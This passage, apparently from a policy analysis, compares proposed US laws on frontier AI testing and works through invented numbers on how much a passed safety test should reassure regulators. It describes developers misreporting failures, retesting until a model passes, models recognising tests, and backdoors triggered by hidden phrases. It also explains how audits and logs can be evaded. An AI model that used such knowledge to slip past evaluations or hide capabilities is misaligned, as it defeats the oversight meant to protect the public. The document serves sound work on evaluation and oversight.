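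A judge does protect companies from officials who misuse the power. Anthropic has reason to want that protection, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Its draft would bar every other federal official from suspending a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The FRONTIER Act also makes its own procedure the only way to stop a model over an imminent catastrophe, even for the president, but it at least leaves the first decision to the Secretary.

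Neither text would let the government stop a model merely because it had failed a test. The government would need evidence of an imminent catastrophe, which a test in a simulated network rarely provides. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that no disclosed incident has yet caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

A separate bill defines the incidents it covers in a way that can exclude the attack that prompted it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the incident must happen outside structured testing and involve a system that the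 company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

### Drafts with government testers or licences

In late November and early December 2026, members of Congress put forward tougher proposals. The strongest, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

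The SAFE AI Act draft combines independent government testing with an embedded assessment. Officials working inside the company could presumably also watch its tests, though their main task would be to run their own. The Commerce Department's testing centre, which has 10 million dollars a year, would need far more money and staff. Hashim and colleagues consider the timetable the draft's biggest problem. The emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A law passed in January 2027 would not fully apply until mid-2028.

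Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. The government would control release, but independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. An official who refused a licence would depend on a verifier's work, much as the FAA depended on Boeing's, although the verifier would work for an organisation separate from the developer.

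In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would set up a government testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department's laboratories design nuclear weapons and have powerful computers and secure buildings, which makes them suitable for secret tests for weapons risks. However, they have less experience with frontier developers than the existing testing centre. Placing the tests there would also separate them from the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. In September 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Congress has not enacted the testing programme.

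Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has outlined a system in which high-risk models would have to be proven safe in isolated government facilities. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework that she has not introduced as a bill.

| Text | Who designs the tests | Who runs them | Who pays | Who may act on the result |
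|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The developer | California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer; verifiers choose methods for their own assessments | The developer, and verifiers if their methods include tests | The developer, which also picks the auditor or verifier | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
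| Anthropic's draft | The developer, and evaluators for their own assessments | The developer and registered evaluators | The developer may pay | A federal judge |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The government sets the standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Presumably the government, for its own evaluators | The Commerce Secretary |
| White House Accord | The developer and whichever auditors it hires | The same | The developer | The developer |

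The FRONTIER Act's July text does not provide for officials to observe developer-run tests, and the published accounts of the other four describe no such provision. Drafters have gone straight from private audits to testing by government staff. They may have little interest in witnessing because there is no agreed test yet for an official to watch, and an official expert enough to be a useful observer could probably run a test instead.

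Government witnessing of developers' tests has not quite disappeared from the debate. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main dispute is over who runs the tests. Democratic negotiator Amy Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. That wording could cover officials attending a company's tests, but the senators had not published a text by mid-September.

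### What the White House Accord binds companies to

The Trump administration has relied on promises from AI companies. In September 2026, the president and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the 308-word White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and mostly concerns measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

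The president's AI task force has since given developers until 31 December to hire their external auditors. A company that missed the deadline would break a promise to the president but not a law. The pact is only 308 words long, which leaves little room to specify what an auditor must examine, how long the work should take or whether anyone must repeat a test. OpenAI already counts its embedded assessments towards meeting the pact.

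Companies may still feel obliged to comply, because the administration buys AI products and has shown that it can suspend a model. But that pressure works best on things the White House can easily see, such as whether a company has hired an auditor. It does much less to make the auditor thorough, and a company can satisfy it by hiring a friendly firm to do a narrow audit.

### The case for private auditors and the case for public ones

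President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and resists rules that might slow an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market, but his administration has been less hands-off in practice. Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise the informal control the White House already has over releases. Unlike that informal control, a statute would give companies reasons for decisions, deadlines and a right to appeal.

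The Carnegie report by Ziosi, Singer and others makes the most considered case for starting with company plans. Governments that act too early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules. The writers want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate models, and they say SB 53 should not be the final step. Since the report was finished, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has moved to the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves are a reason to treat the report's support for relying on company expertise with some care, though they don't refute its argument.

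Their case is strong for risks that nobody yet knows how to test. A fixed official test would soon be out of date, while published frameworks let outsiders compare companies' practices. Their case is weaker for hacking, because UK AISI already has tests it can run on any company's model, so lawmakers can get evidence that does not come from the developer.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the model of licensed private verifiers, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a law. But competition could also lower standards if developers chose the most lenient verifier. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the AP that oversight was getting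 harder as models became more powerful.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, is more open to government-run assessment. It argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might assess them faster and more independently than a private industry that would first have to be built. The argument is persuasive because the government would not need thousands of inspectors. However, it would still need people who could elicit a model's full abilities, and the companies pay such people very well.

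OpenAI published its own plan in June 2026. The plan would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to evaluate models before release but would not let the centre block them. If the centre missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that this requirement would bind companies only to the extent that the centre could keep up with evaluations. If the centre were underfunded, developers would release models on schedule before the centre had tested them.

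Anthropic's position has shifted more. In June it proposed an FAA-style regime in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed its tests. Its October draft was narrower, although a spokesperson said it represented the June proposals. On 30 November, Dario Amodei published a new outline, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes. The outline includes independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, evaluators with "employee-like access", and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This is much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the October draft, but it is unclear which version Anthropic would support as legislation.

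Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the October draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went beyond what other frontier developers had done, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The Center for Democracy and Technology has focused on secrecy and asked the White House to release its testing framework. Releasing the framework would improve testing by either private auditors or government testers.

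### Federal rules and stronger state laws

Developers want a single set of national rules. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors shared that aim, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill's July text would therefore have barred states from imposing new substantive transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, and OpenAI's plan would replace them with federal versions.

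The Institute for Security and Technology warns, in its critique of OpenAI's plan, that Congress could override state laws before the federal system works. The FRONTIER Act's July text has the same weakness. It doesn't delay the bar on state rules, but it would give developers a year to obtain their first compliance audit. The first assessment by a verifier could come even later, because the largest companies would have a year from the day the government licensed a verifier able to take them on as clients.

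Trahan has since revised the bill so that states could keep stronger laws. Citing Politico, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December. The original went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. He had hoped for a hearing there in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December.

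The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, two weeks after the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced its outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. Baker Botts described Anthropic's October text as an early, private draft.

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Audit and disclosure requirements probably have the best chance of passing, because large developers and safety advocates both support them, as the California Democrat Sam Liccardo has observed. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31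 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto. Of the three leading bills, only the SAFE AI Act is bipartisan, and it has one Republican sponsor.

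## How much a passed test should reassure

Whichever audit law or bill takes effect, an official will have to decide how much to believe a report that a model has passed a safety test. A pass can be wrong because the test missed the danger or because the developer reported a failure as a pass.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose developers test 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous. These numbers and the error rates below are invented. Safe models always pass. The test misses 30 per cent of the dangerous models, and developers report 20 per cent of their failures as passes when nobody is watching.

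Of the 100 dangerous models, 30 pass and 70 fail. The developers report 14 of those 70 failures as passes. An official who only reads the reports sees 944 passes: 900 safe models, 30 dangerous models that passed, and 14 dangerous models that failed. The chance that a model with a reported pass is dangerous is therefore 44 in 944, or 4.7 per cent, down from 10 per cent before the test.

If a witness stops all the misreporting, the 14 false passes disappear. That leaves 30 dangerous models among 930 passes, or 3.2 per cent.

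Now suppose every model that passed the witnessed test must also pass a second test, which also misses 30 per cent of dangerous models. If the errors of the two tests are independent, the second test catches 21 of the 30 dangerous models that passed the first. Nine remain among 909 passes, or 1.0 per cent. If the two tests miss the same models, all 30 pass again and the chance that a passed model is dangerous stays at 3.2 per cent.

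| Basis for the pass | Dangerous models that pass | All passes | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own report | 30 + 14 = 44 | 944 | 4.7% |
| Witnessed test | 30 | 930 | 3.2% |
| Witnessed test, then one with independent errors | 30 × 0.3 = 9 | 909 | 1.0% |
| Witnessed test, then one with the same blind spots | 30 | 930 | 3.2% |

Witnessing removes misreporting, but removing blind spots takes a different test, because repeating the developer's test removes few of them. An agency that reran the same test would expose the 14 false reports, as a witness would have, but would miss most or all of the 30 cases caused by blind spots.

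A different test also catches some of the misreported failures. If the agency sent no witness but ran its own test on all 944 models, it would miss 30 per cent of the 44 dangerous ones, or about 13. The chance that a model that passed was dangerous would be 1.4 per cent, less than half the chance with a witness alone. With these numbers, an agency that could afford only one of the two should run its own test.

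If the developer's test is very good, a witness would reduce the risk more than the agency's own test would. If the developer's test missed only 5 per cent of dangerous models, a witness would reduce the chance that a model that passed is dangerous from 2.6 to 0.6 per cent. If a weak harness made the test miss 80 per cent, a witness would reduce that chance only from 8.5 to 8.2 per cent. Witnessing is therefore most useful where regulators already have a test they can trust.

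Repeated attempts can make even honest passes misleading. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) told NPR that evaluations can inform a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again. This is good practice if the fixes work. But suppose they do nothing, and a dangerous model has an independent 30 per cent chance of passing each time. After three attempts, about 66 of the 100 dangerous models will have passed at least once (1 − 0.7³), and the chance of danger after a pass will be 6.8 per cent. That chance is higher than in the example with dishonest developers, even though every pass was real. A witness therefore needs to know how many times the model failed before the official session.

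### Making the second test different

In practice, two tests usually fall somewhere between being completely independent and missing exactly the same dangerous models. If the new test caught half of the 30 dangerous models that the developer's test missed, a model that passed both tests would have a 1.6 per cent chance of being dangerous.

Two tests are likely to share blind spots if the testers look for the same danger with similar tasks and harnesses, or if the model recognises both as tests. Hiring another organisation does not by itself change these conditions. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) distinguishes outside assessments that confirm a developer's claims from those that add independent methods or expertise. In the example, confirmation addresses the 14 false reports, but finding the other 30 dangerous models requires new methods and expertise.

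Road tests gave regulators a different kind of evidence about Volkswagen's cars, and examining a model's internal workings might do the same for AI. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) liken testing a model only by its answers to doing biology without a microscope. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. A tester could ask thousands of questions without using that phrase. Measuring how sensitive the model's internal calculations are to particular inputs may reveal the backdoor anyway. These methods also produce errors, but probably not the same ones as a question-and-answer test.

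Developers publish little outside testing of any kind. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that developers ran 68 per cent of 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents they publish with their models. The same few outside evaluators appear across companies, and developers fund some of them. If these evaluators use the same methods at every company, a weakness in those methods can affect the whole industry. However, the paper counts only what companies and funders disclose, and one good outside test may be worth more than many internal ones.

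### What four levels of assurance leave to trust

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for audits, based on how much the auditor takes on trust. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, published the paper in January 2026 alongside the launch of AVERI, according to Fortune (2026). AVERI stands to gain from demand for audits, but the levels are also useful to sceptics.

| Level | Access the auditor needs | What the auditor still takes on trust | Estimated cost |
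|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks or a few months of black-box access to several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months of grey-box access, samples of logs, safety documents and interviews | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
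| 3: high | Years of white-box access to all models, with authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous access for several separate teams, hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way round the checks | Several million dollars a year |

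*Summarised from Brundage and colleagues, who describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.*

An auditor at Level 1 runs a private set of tests, so may find dangers that the developer's test missed. But the auditor is likely to miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, and cannot tell whether the company has undisclosed systems. At Level 2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which can expose cherry-picked results. They also compare statistical signatures of the tested model and the one on sale to check that they match.

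Levels 3 and 4 are designed to detect deliberate deception. The paper suggests that Level 4 might eventually be used to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. In January, the paper described Level 3 as at least very difficult and Level 4 as infeasible, though it said both might become possible in 2027 with heavy investment. It recommended Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Fortune notes that Level 1 resembles the outside tests that AI companies already undergo.

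A witnessed test is hard to place on this scale because the witness has better evidence about one run than many auditors would have, but takes almost everything else on trust.

The levels also describe confidence in the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and give several ways it can happen:

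- The company may have a more dangerous model in internal use.
- It may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test.
- Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together.
- A thief who steals the model can run it without the company's safeguards.

The percentages in the worked example apply only to the version and set-up that the testers examined, and a change to either could make them out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when any of them stops being true.

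### Too few staff and too little computing power

Critics of government testing doubt that officials could do it well. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point to the US government's "dearth of technical expertise" in this area and warn that broad rules would divert scarce attention from the most serious risks. They propose regulating a small number of large companies instead, and estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems.

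With so few companies, the cost of testing would be manageable, though hiring would be harder than finding the money. If five developers each released four major models a year, 20 Level 1 examinations would cost $6 million to $12 million. That could use up CAISSI's whole annual budget of $10 million, so the critics are right about the centre as it stands. But Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of producing frontier systems at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so the tests would add very little to the total.

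A government also does not need to build every test itself. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues propose choosing who builds each test according to the risk and the method. Public bodies suit tests that need classified information or strong independence from the companies, and can hire contractors for rare skills. Grants to outside researchers suit experimental methods, and developers can build tests that need their own expertise and deep access. Thurnherr and colleagues also caution officials against overestimating the need for secrecy. Much of the work on biological risk, such as testing whether a model can help someone fix a failed laboratory procedure, needs no security clearance.

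Shared tools and a larger pool of evaluators would also help. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor, who set up CAISSI and now runs an AI company, calls for public, standardised testing tools because the capacity to check AI is growing more slowly than AI's abilities. He cites new mathematical results from an OpenAI system, which outsiders could check because they came with proofs. There is no comparable proof that a model will not help a hacker. An agency would also still need some private tasks alongside the public ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators. A government short of staff could then hire accredited evaluators.

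### Secrets on both sides

Each outsider with access to a model is another target for thieves, and a leaked frontier model could do more harm than the test was meant to prevent. Tlaie and Farrell list model theft, model tampering and data extraction among the risks of remote testing, and consider hostile states a significant threat.

Tlaie and Farrell describe a form of deep access in which the tester can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and produced a matrix that matches kinds of access with kinds of risk. An agency could use such a matrix to request only the access a particular test requires.

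Government testers also have secret tasks to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an outside test of a private model must protect both parties. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read, could hold the tasks and the model together and release only the agreed results. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried OpenMined's software for this, but only on small systems not in commercial use. The method is promising, but nobody has shown that it works for a full test of a frontier model.

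### Weaker elicitation than the developer's

An agency may fail to bring out abilities that the developer's engineers could. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models as chatbots and prompted them as a user would. A tester who still worked this way would learn little about a model that can use tools and work for hours.

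The harm from a weak government test depends on whether it replaces the developer's test or adds to it. In the worked example, if the agency's test missed 80 per cent of dangerous models but its errors were independent of the witnessed test's, adding it would still catch 6 of the 30 dangerous models that had passed. The chance that a model that passed is dangerous would fall from 3.2 to 2.6 per cent. If the agency's test replaced the developer's, 80 dangerous models would pass and that chance would be 8.2 per cent.

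The agency should therefore ask for the developer's best harness and results, then try to beat them with its own methods.

### Delay

A government test can delay a useful product and give foreign rivals time to catch up. Officials can shorten the delay by doing much of the work before the final version exists. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor whatever changes from day to day. Testers could also start on an earlier checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final version.

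Some delay would remain, including for safe models. The worked example assumes that safe models always pass, but real tests sometimes fail them. If each test wrongly failed 10 per cent of the 900 safe models, one test would delay 90 of them, and two independent tests would delay 171. People who needed those models, including engineers looking for security flaws to repair, would have to wait. That delay is easier to justify when testing whether a model can help with biological weapons than when testing for minor misbehaviour. Thurnherr and colleagues also advise that when a risk is urgent and no good test for it exists, whoever can build one fastest should do so, even if that is not the government.

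### Official approval can lull the public

People may relax once they hear the government has tested a model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR it was "very difficult" to ensure that results reveal much beyond the settings of the test. A hospital manager who sees only that a model passed will not know what those settings were.

The risk that remains after a good result adds up across models. In the worked example, a model has a 1.0 per cent chance of being dangerous after two independent passes. If companies released 20 such models a year, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be about 18 per cent, compared with about 48 per cent if each had passed only a single witnessed test. Complacency could cancel the benefit of the extra test. That test reduces the chance of danger to about a third of what it was, so the expected harm would hardly fall if official approval led people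 to give the model three times as much opportunity to do damage.

Officials can reduce this problem by claiming only what they tested. Brundage and colleagues offer a sample conclusion for Level 1, in which the auditor reports that, in three weeks with limited access, it found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That wording is much harder to mistake for a guarantee than an official seal is. A law could also forbid companies to advertise a government test as approval. Some people would still read too much into a government pass, but they can do the same with a developer's own pass, which rests on weaker evidence.

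### Mixed designs

Several arrangements let a government check more than a witness could without running every test itself.

The developer can run every test while the agency repeats a random sample without warning, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. If the agency repeats one test in five, a developer that falsifies one result has a 20 per cent chance of getting caught, and one that falsifies five has a 67 per cent chance. Most of the benefit comes from deterrence. If developers in the worked example kept cheating, the re-tests would expose only about 3 of the 14 false passes, and the chance of danger would fall from 4.7 to 4.4 per cent. The penalty therefore has to be severe enough to change their behaviour. The agency should also run some of its re-tests with a different harness or a higher token limit.

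**Government-held tasks on developers' machines.** The agency writes the tasks and keeps them secret, as NIST does with its photographs, and the developer supplies the model and the computing power. The agency avoids much of the cost, and the model stays on the developer's premises. Until secure enclaves work for large models, however, the agency must either trust the developer not to record the tasks or replace them after each use. Its staff must still do some of the elicitation.

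In a tamper-evident log, software gives each entry a fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If somebody changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. If the developer also sends the agency the newest fingerprint every day, the developer cannot secretly rewrite the whole log. An official could then see that engineers had tried five harnesses and reported the weakest, or that a model had failed twice before it passed.

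Nobody can tell from the log whether an entry was true when the software recorded it, or whether the company ran other tests on a machine outside the system. Brundage and colleagues would look for hidden work by accounting for the company's processor use, which is technically difficult. They place logging across a company's whole infrastructure at Level 4. A log that covered only safety tests should be much easier to build, but also easier to avoid.

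These arrangements work better together. The log would give the agency a complete list of recorded tests to sample from, and the agency would use the secret tasks to look for dangers that none of the developer's tests could find.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

The second test in the worked example makes people safer only if somebody acts on its 21 extra findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that companies act on such findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible hazard under developers' own safety policies.

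Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86 per cent, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

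Companies may have acted on some of the findings counted in the 86 per cent figure. A company may fix a flaw quietly because publicity would help attackers or embarrass it, or it may fix the flaw in its next model without mentioning who found it. OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT Agent shows that a company can act quickly and credit a government tester. But when a company says nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has fixed the flaw, and a regulator should not assume that it has.

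In the worked example, if companies acted on only 14 per cent of the 21 extra findings, they would hold back about three of those dangerous models and release the other 18. The share of dangerous models among those released would then be 2.9 per cent instead of 1.0, and most of the benefit of the independent test would be lost. This assumption is pessimistic because it treats every finding without a public response as one that the company ignored.

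The Belfer Center compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and checking the repairs. A law could require a developer to answer each serious finding by a deadline and describe what it had changed, confidentially if publication would help attackers. The testers could then retry the same attack and some variations. In last summer's review of OpenAI's monitoring, the company said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.
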